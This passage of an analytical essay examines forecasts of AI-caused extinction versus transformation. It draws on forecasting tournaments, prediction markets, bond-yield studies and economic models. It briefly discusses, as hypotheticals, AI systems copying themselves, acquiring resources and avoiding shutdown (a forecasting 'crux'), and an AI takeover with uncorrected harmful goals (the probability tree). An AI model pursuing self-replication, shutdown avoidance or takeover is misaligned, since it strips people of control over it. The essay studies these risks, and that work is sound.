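By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Both groups also thought capable AI was likely. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

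The concerned group expected AI to become far more capable than humans much sooner than the sceptics did, and thought it more likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger more effectively than the concerned group expected. Teams in the 2022 tournament had also argued over how hard it would be to kill everyone. Some pointed to the millions of people in remote places, whom an AI would have little reason to spend great effort hunting down. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has thought of yet, and might need to succeed only once.

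#### Looking for evidence that would settle it by 2030

The institute asked both groups for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

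The expected effect is small partly because sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. Karger says in the 80,000 Hours interview that they gave it about a 1% chance. If it had happened, they would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the concerned group's estimate.

#### Similar expectations over a thousand years

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. The median forecast was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants.

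If the risk were constant, a 30% chance over a thousand years would imply about a 2.7% chance by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12%. The sceptics must therefore have expected the danger to grow after 2100, or thought that most of these outcomes would fall short of extinction or permanent collapse, and both are likely. When the institute asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

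This displacement would count as a transformation under almost any definition, and not everyone in the study thought it would be bad. So the sceptics gave low estimates of catastrophe by 2100 and also expected transformation to come late. Someone who accepts their view of the danger but expects AI to take over much sooner cannot use their 0.12% estimate unchanged.

### Base rates or detailed arguments

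These disagreements came from a difference in method. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They doubted theoretical arguments with several steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. Concerned participants gave such theoretical arguments more weight. They also pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out.

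The example of the mammals is also a base rate, but it comes from a different class of events. The sceptics count all the years in which civilisation did not end, while the concerned group counts the few occasions when a much more intelligent species appeared. Forecasters cannot determine which class AI belongs to by counting. They have to argue that AI resembles either a new species or earlier technology in the ways that matter, and sceptics distrust that kind of argument.

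Their distrust has good grounds. A story with many plausible steps can seem convincing even when the steps are unlikely to all come true, and people have a poor record of predicting advanced AI. But an extremely low estimate requires a great deal of distrust. Suppose the risk is 20% if the concerned group's reasoning is right. A sceptic whose overall estimate is 0.12% can then give that reasoning at most a 0.6% chance of being right. If she gave it 10%, her estimate would be at least 2%. The sceptics' late dates make their position easier to defend, because someone can accept much of the argument and still think it applies mainly after 2100.

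Mixing base rates with detailed arguments in this way also limits how high the estimate can go. A concerned participant who is 70% confident in an argument for a 25% risk, and otherwise expects a risk near zero, should say 17.5%. Anyone who takes both methods seriously will usually reach an estimate well above the base rate and below the argument's figure.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

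By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with results. On questions in the experts' own fields, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Among tournament participants, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse.

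Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
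| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results are far from independent, because similar improvements in language models probably lay behind all of them. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. Treated as a single surprise of average size, the results favour the experts by about 3 to 1, which is a reason, though not an overwhelming one, to trust the experts more about the pace of AI.

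Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, the reverse of the result for AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. In each field the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their greater accuracy on AI could come partly from a general optimism about their own subject that happened to be right this time.

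Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions suited such rules, because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports the sceptics' reliance on base rates less than it seems to. The two rules also lead to very different forecasts about AI, since a forecaster who extended a steep trend could have expected the Olympiad result, which the no-change rule would have missed.

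The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This is a reason to prefer a tournament's median to any single scholar's estimate, at least for forecasts two or three years ahead.

#### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected rapid progress

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checked the predictions of a group of forecasters who expected fast progress. These 421 people had made predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. As a group, they were far more worried than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

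| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
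| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, considering how fast the scores rose. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, predicting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was already out of date. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

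These forecasters had an easier task than the participants in the 2022 tournament, because they were looking about one year ahead instead of nearly three and had already seen two more years of progress. So their success does not show that worried people forecast better. Within the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### From 2025 to 2100

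The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of several long-term risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The participants who had been most accurate so far were about as worried as the rest, so short-range accuracy does not help in choosing between high and low estimates of extinction risk.

A correlation near zero is weak evidence, because 38 questions on subjects from hydrogen to bioweapons may measure the wrong skill. Judging how well society will control an advanced AI has little in common with predicting a test score. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions looking up to about two years ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that any gains from better forecasting methods may be limited to forecasts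 one to five years ahead.

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which extinction forecast was more accurate. A reader who finds the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction by AI equally credible should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 50.7% if humanity survives, because survival was very likely under both forecasts. A forecaster would need hundreds of comparable cases to tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk, but humanity's future provides only one.

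Progress toward transformation is easier to check along the way. Annual growth in world output would probably have to pass through 5% and 10% before reaching 15%, and improvements in AI are visible every few months. Short-range accuracy is therefore more informative about when transformation might begin than about how it would end. Someone who concludes from recent results that AGI will almost certainly arrive by 2070 could use the participants' forecasts conditional on that arrival, which put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Both figures are higher than the groups' overall forecasts, but the experts' is still six times the superforecasters'.

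The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been much more accurate about how fast AI would advance. It is less clear how much that should raise anyone's estimate of catastrophe, since the sceptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

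## Prediction platforms, interest rates and economic models

A tournament records what its participants thought over a few months, while forecasting platforms keep questions open for years, so the forecasts can change with events. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the market price serves as the forecast. Prices in ordinary financial markets may also contain information about the long-term future.

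### Metaculus forecasts of extinction and advanced AI

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that the average Metaculus estimate for human extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points. A more direct question from 2017, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters.

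The word "almost" may explain most of the gap. An older Metaculus summary counted any event that destroyed at least 95% of the population within 25 years as near or complete extinction, which could leave about 400 million people alive. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. Multiplying 5% by 22% gives 1.1%, very close to the direct forecast. The match may be partly luck, since the 22% forecast came from only 44 people.

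Metaculus forecasters also gave a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. They therefore considered a catastrophe on that scale 33 times as likely as extinction. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament considered it nine times as likely as extinction.

Metaculus forecasters consider advanced AI much more likely than extinction. In April 2026 their median date for transformative AI was 2032. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95% since autumn 2023. Dividing 95% by the 1% for extinction gives a ratio of 95 to 1, but the arrival of human-level AI would not in itself transform the human future. Few people have answered questions that come closer to measuring such a transformation. By June 2026, 144 had forecast when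 world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year, compared with over 1,900 for the date of general AI.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) stood at 2%, with 142 forecasters. Anyone who accepts that figure and also gives AGI a 95% chance by 2040 should put extinction by 2100 at 1.9% or more, about twice the direct forecast. Different people answered each question, and rounding could explain part of the difference. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the community forecast as one careful person's view.

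### Why a bet on extinction cannot pay out

Markets are no better than scoring rules at rewarding forecasts of extinction. Suppose a market sells one contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity has died out, and another that pays $1 if humanity has survived. The extinction contract is worthless. The survival contract pays in the same circumstances as a safe bond that matures in 2100, so it should cost the same, about 11 cents at 3% interest.

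A trader who raised her probability of extinction from 1% to 50% would value the survival contract and the bond less, by the same proportion. The two would still cost the same, so anyone who compared their prices would conclude that traders saw no risk of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that Metaculus forecasts of extinction are probably too optimistic, because forecasters earn reputation points and "points won't matter if everybody dies". The forecasts are not zero, so many forecasters evidently care about being honest or about looking reasonable to others today. But nobody knows how much the incentive lowers the average forecast.

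The bias is weaker for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, since most forecasters would survive to receive their scores, and it hardly affects questions about the arrival of AI. Platform forecasts therefore tend to understate the likelihood of extinction relative to both smaller catastrophes and transformation.

One way around the problem is to bet on opinions. Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI* pays according to the probability that AI researchers give to extinction or a similarly bad outcome once AGI exists. In April 2025 traders gave an 84% chance that the researchers' median would be above 5%, 67% that it would be above 10%, and 25% that it would be above 20%. The median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 5% for an extremely bad outcome, so traders seemed to expect researchers to become more worried. Like reciprocal scoring, this market can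 pay out while people are still alive, but it rewards predicting what researchers will believe, whether or not they are right. It also leaves out futures in which AGI kills everyone before anyone can survey the researchers.

Another solution is to pay the worried person first. A lender who wants 3% a year gives her $100 today, and she owes $134 in ten years if humanity survives. If she puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 20%, she should be willing to owe as much as $168, because she sees only an 80% chance of having to repay. The lender can therefore work out her probability from the most she would agree to owe.

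In practice, she has no reason to offer $168 if a bank will lend to her for $134. She also benefits only if she spends the money before the end, which makes it harder for the lender to trust that she could repay. An early-payment bet is a loan, and one worried borrower doesn't affect interest rates. If most investors shared her view, however, rates would rise.

### The argument from interest rates

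In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use real interest rates (rates after inflation) to infer what investors believe about the future. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, because an extra dollar is worth more to them today, and people who expect everyone to be dead by then have no reason to save. Both groups want to save less and borrow more, so either expectation should raise real interest rates.

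The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives an interest rate of 3%, while AI-driven growth of 30% gives 31%.

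But the rate would also be 31% if growth stayed at 2% and an extinction hazard of 28% a year raised ρ to 29%. The rate depends on the sum of the growth term and ρ, just as the time until either transformation or extinction depends on the sum of their hazards. A high rate could therefore show that investors expect one of the two, but not which one.

Real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. The researchers concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

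#### How much risk a low rate can hide

The 31% figure makes the test look more sensitive than it is, because it assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that they see some chance that a bond's payment will be worthless by the time it arrives, because everyone is either dead or so rich that an extra dollar no longer matters. The bond's price should fall by that percentage. Spreading the loss over the bond's life gives the increase in its yearly yield, the return an investor earns by holding it to the end:

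| Chance that the payment is worthless | Added yield, 10-year bond | Added yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The middle column supports Chow and colleagues' claim that markets were rejecting the very shortest timelines, since real rates in their data never went above 5%. The evidence about 30-year timelines is much weaker, because a 10% chance of either extreme would add less than half a percentage point to the 30-year rate, which moved by more than 1.6 points within 2022.

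Most published estimates of extinction risk are too small for this method to detect. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 6% by 2100, or about 0.08% a year. An investor who fully believed this estimate would want a yield only about 0.08 percentage points higher, a difference that ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing could easily hide.

#### Evidence for the two effects

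Chow and colleagues have good evidence that expected growth raises real rates. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Survey forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But none of these countries came close to 30% growth, so the method relies on the same relationship holding far outside the range of the data.

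The evidence about extinction is indirect because no market data cover a period when the risk changed by a large, measurable amount. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on how people respond to news about their own lifespans. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less, but Chow and colleagues consider these studies severely limited.

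Unlike fear of extinction, fear of a disaster with survivors probably lowers interest rates, because people who expect to live but fear becoming poor have a reason to save more. A forecaster therefore cannot treat collapse as a milder version of extinction when reading bond prices. If investors feared both, the opposing effects could partly cancel, and rates might look normal.

#### When good news about AI might not raise rates

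Uncertainty also encourages saving. With σ set at 1, a version of the formula subtracts half the variance of consumption growth. If AI raised the standard deviation of that growth to 15 percentage points, the rate would fall by about 1.1 points, enough to offset the effect of a one-point rise in expected growth.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a related exception, in which growth keeps bringing new goods that people badly want. An extra dollar could then stay valuable however rich people become, so they would still have a reason to save. The same could happen if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with others, since growth that lifted everyone equally would leave nobody feeling richer.

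Under either assumption, the prospect of extinction would raise interest rates but the prospect of a good transformation would leave them unchanged, so a sharp rise would point towards extinction. Few economists would accept either assumption in its pure form, but both show that the effect an interest rate should have on a forecaster's *ratio* depends on what people would want in a much richer world.

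Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households competing to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and finds that this competition could also raise interest rates well before any breakthrough.

Stock prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it should lower their price. A good transformation would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. High share prices for AI companies therefore do not show that investors consider extinction unlikely.

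### What happened to bond yields when new AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in yields instead of their level. The first version of their paper covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that long-term yields would have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

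Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce such large changes. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the probability was about 4% after they corrected for testing many bonds at once. For a window of 30 days, it was 13%.

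They also split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer, as it did around the time of 17 releases, or further away, as it did around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 that seemed to be good news about the speed of progress. The corresponding probabilities for this group were 0.7% and 4%. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily be due to chance. Removing any one release made little difference, but removing some combinations of two or three made the results statistically insignificant.

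#### Reading the fall literally

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall in yields means investors lowered their expectations of growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity). To explain the fall, each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

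Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to a fall of 2.9 percentage points in the annual probability. The annual probability would have had to start at 2.9% or higher, which would mean that in late 2022 investors saw a nearly 60% chance that the world would end or scarcity would disappear within 30 years. That is very hard to believe when the 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find their estimates surprisingly large and consider the model's assumptions implausible.

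They also use a more direct test, which compares an ordinary government bond with an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction or in a world without scarcity, so a change in the probability of either outcome should move both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change around AI releases for maturities of nine years or more, so a change in those probabilities cannot be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

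#### Other explanations

Several economists have proposed ways for yields to fall while expected growth rises. In a 2026 paper that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, Maresca argues that AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares. If the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, they will want to save more even as the economy grows, which would lower yields. His other model implies the opposite. Ricardo Caballero suggests that wealthy households will save much of what they gain from AI, which will push rates down.

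In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron also question whether falling yields mean lower hopes for growth. Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this explanation, because the cost of insuring against a US default did not change much around the releases.

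None of these explanations clearly predicts that yields would fall on good news without rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases may not have been very bad. Even when the forecast date for one definition of general AI moved later, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI by 2040 usually stayed the same or rose.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, built on the first version of the study. He found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This is hard to explain if yields respond only to the overall pace of AI, but would make more sense if investors also cared about who will receive the gains.

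The study is therefore reasonable evidence that investors think AI will affect the whole economy, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely transformation is compared with extinction. The fall in yields could reflect less hope of abundance, less fear of extinction, more fear of a disaster that leaves survivors, or more demand for bonds from people who are becoming rich.

### Models that trade growth against extinction

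Economists can also put both extremes into one model and ask how much risk would be worth taking. Growiec and Prettner start with a tree of four questions, each with its own probability:

- *p*₁: transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the chosen period
- *p*₂: it takes over the main decisions in society
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
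- *p*₄: its goals start out well, but it does not correct them when they later turn out to be harmful

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have led to that point. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with invented values, chosen to produce totals close to various published estimates. Their formula also gives the probability of every other outcome:

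| Illustration | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Takeover, lasting abundance | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 80% | 18% | 1.62% | 0.38% |

The first three rows have similar probabilities of disaster, but the chance of lasting abundance ranges from about 6% to 65%. Readers can therefore infer very little from a published probability of doom about how likely its author thinks a wonderful future is.

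Growiec and Prettner think a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. Once machines made the decisions, output could grow by perhaps 20–30% a year, as fast as computing power has grown historically. If Growiec and Prettner are right, someone who expects people to stay in control should give low probabilities to both extremes. But a takeover may not be necessary, since people might keep a few important decisions and leave the rest to machines without slowing growth much.

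#### The risk a planner would accept

The model's main purpose is to determine how much risk a benevolent planner should tolerate for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on whether wealth can keep making life better without limit.

Suppose a year of life today has a value of 6 on some scale, and extinction has a value of 0. If every tenfold increase in consumption adds 2.3, there is no ceiling. Alternatively, extra wealth might matter less and less, so that the value of a year can never exceed 7. A planner who must choose between today's world forever and a single gamble on AI would accept these risks of extinction:

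| AI multiplies consumption by | No ceiling | Ceiling of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| An unlimited amount | almost 100% | 14% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why economists can agree about the facts but disagree about whether to go ahead. According to Growiec and Prettner, the economist Charles Jones showed in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) that the gains from AI can outweigh the loss from extinction if those gains have no ceiling. The main version of Growiec and Prettner's own model has a ceiling, and its planner may prefer to do without transformative AI if the risk of extinction cannot be eliminated.

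They also differ from Jones in allowing the danger to continue after a takeover that at first goes well, whereas he models the arrival of AI as a single gamble. If a 1% annual risk of extinction remained, humanity would last only another 100 years on average, however rich it became. A planner facing this continuing danger would accept much less risk than one facing a single gamble.

#### Accepting a risk is different from expecting it

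The planner's table shows how much risk a planner would accept and does not forecast the actual risk. A planner who would accept a 14% risk might believe the actual risk is 1%, or 50%. Growiec and Prettner make no forecast because the uncertainty is so great.

People can also call for heavy spending on safety while estimating that the danger is low. On either scale in the example, people should be willing to give up nearly 6% of their consumption permanently to remove a 1% risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety.

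Behaviour can also make people seem less worried about a risk than they are. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. These leaders might think that the potential gains justify such a risk, or that rivals would build the same systems anyway. Either way, their decision to continue is not good evidence that they privately believe the risk is small.

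## How wording, answer format and averaging change the ratio

A question's wording and answer format affect the probabilities people report, much more for rare events than for likely ones. A change of format can therefore multiply the ratio of transformation to extinction without changing anyone's view of the future. The method of averaging a group's answers can also change the ratio, though by much less.

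### Percentages and odds

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median answers of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

They then went back to the same people with a different format. This time they first showed ten examples of events with known probabilities, including:

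- 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000 that a person dies from lightning at some point in life
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes US president

Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Their estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also fell sharply.

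For extinction, the second answer is 750,000 times smaller than the first. If someone gives transformation a 50% chance, their ratio of transformation to extinction is 10 to 1 using the first answer and 7.5 million to 1 using the second.

The organisers introduced the odds format and the examples together, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the fall. A cleaner experiment would show one group the same rare events as percentages, and ask another group for odds after showing them only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

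In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ezra Karger says he thinks people often can't tell a 2% chance from 1 in 300,000. They may give a small percentage just to mean "unlikely". He gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, she told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

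The very low answers may be no more precise. When the organisers repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than any of the listed examples. The original median of 1 in 15 million is also suspiciously close to the listed odds of a newborn becoming president.

A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is also hard to defend as a forecast. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but this figure would make them several hundred times less likely to die out than a typical mammalian species, even with the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases included.

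The graduates also gave a year for human extinction, with a median answer of 2500. If they meant the year by which extinction is as likely as not, and the risk is constant, the chance by 2100 is about 11%. If the chance by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, extinction would take about 800 million years to become as likely as not. The dates are therefore much closer to the percentage answers than to the odds answers. But asking for a date also anchors people, since few would think to write a year hundreds of millions of years away.

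### Whether experts are as easily moved

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. The effect would probably be smaller in those groups, because many of the experts had already formed considered views about extinction, and superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities than most graduates.

Even if the effect were smaller, and the odds format lowered the superforecasters' median for extinction by a factor of 1,000, that median would fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000 and their ratio of AGI to extinction would rise from 75:1 to 75,000:1. The organisers also gave tournament participants earlier experts' estimates where these existed, which could have served as anchors.

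The answer format didn't stop some tournament participants from giving very small probabilities. Grilo (2024) calculates in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that, of the participants who gave extinction by 2100 a probability above zero, one in twenty put it at about 1 in 100,000 or less. Those participants clearly knew how to express a very small risk, but it is much less clear whether the people who answered 1% had weighed it against 0.01%.

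Researchers can test formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger tried this informally on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after he gave her the lightning figure. The true figure is roughly 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure raised her estimate, so reference events don't always lower people's estimates.

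One person's guess is weak evidence. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's research aims. Karger described a larger experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats seemed to produce more accurate answers about rare events. He warned that the result came from only a few hundred people and might not hold up. Even a format that works for bee stings might not work for extinction, because stings have a base rate that people can partly sense from experience.

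Experts' extinction estimates deserve a wider margin of error than their transformation estimates until someone runs the odds experiment on experts. A person who thinks transformation is about as likely as not will write roughly 50% or "1 in 2", so the format is unlikely to change her answer much.

### Different wordings in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys provide better evidence about AI researchers, because the team gave different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. Grace and colleagues asked some for the probability that HLMI would exist within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked others for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

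In 2023, answers from the first group, which saw the fixed-years version, implied an even chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the second group's answers implied an even chance within 17. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

A doubling like this affects the ratio less than one might expect. If the yearly hazard is constant, a 50% chance within 17 years means about 4.1% a year, and a 50% chance within 34 years means about 2.0%. Suppose that HLMI counts as transformation and that other catastrophes have a hazard of 0.1% a year. Transformation is then 41 times as likely as another catastrophe to come first with the 17-year forecast, and 20 times as likely with the 34-year one. But if 9% of transformations also end in catastrophe, the ratios of good to bad endings are about 8 to 1 and 6.5 to 1 respectively. Most of the danger in this example comes from the transformation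 itself, so an earlier date makes both good and bad endings come sooner.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared similar formats on questions that could be scored within months. Its 1,147 participants forecast quantities such as exchange rates, either by giving a probability for each of several ranges or by giving the values that matched fixed probabilities from 5% to 95%. Participants' accuracy in the first and last rounds correlated at 0.58 when they gave values and 0.26 when they gave probabilities.

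Fixed probabilities therefore make it easier to identify good forecasters, although some participants misunderstood them and gave values in an impossible order. A format can measure skill consistently and still push everyone's dates in the same direction, so this doesn't show that the 17-year answer is closer to the truth than the 34-year one.

#### Every task or every occupation

The gap was much larger when the AI Impacts team asked about jobs instead of tasks. Respondents in 2023 gave an even chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116. The occupation date was more than sixty years later in all three surveys, even though occupations consist largely of tasks and machines that could do every task should therefore be able to do every job, or come very close.

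Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science continues without disruption. And before the occupation question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that machines would struggle with may have made it harder to imagine machines doing every job.

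When asked about tasks, researchers think it more likely than not that machines will be able to do everything people do by 2100, but when asked about occupations, they think it less likely than not.

A third method supports the earlier date. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. But individual areas may well reach human level before machines can do everything, so this is only modest support.

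#### Three questions about extinction

Wording made less difference to AI researchers' estimates of extinction. Each respondent answered one of three versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment:

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

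In the second row, 51% of respondents chose 10% or more, so that group's median is 10%, compared with 5% for the other two. A headline writer could report that the risk had doubled, even though the share choosing 10% or more was only a few percentage points higher than in the other groups.

In the first two rows, answers to the second question are four percentage points higher than answers to the first. They should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. The difference could be due to chance, but a theory in psychology would predict it.

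### Listing more ways for something to happen

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in the 1990s, starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, called its support, *s*. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Splitting the description of an event into parts usually raises the total probability people give it, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. "Catastrophe" and "catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or anything else" describe the same event, but the second tends to get a higher probability.

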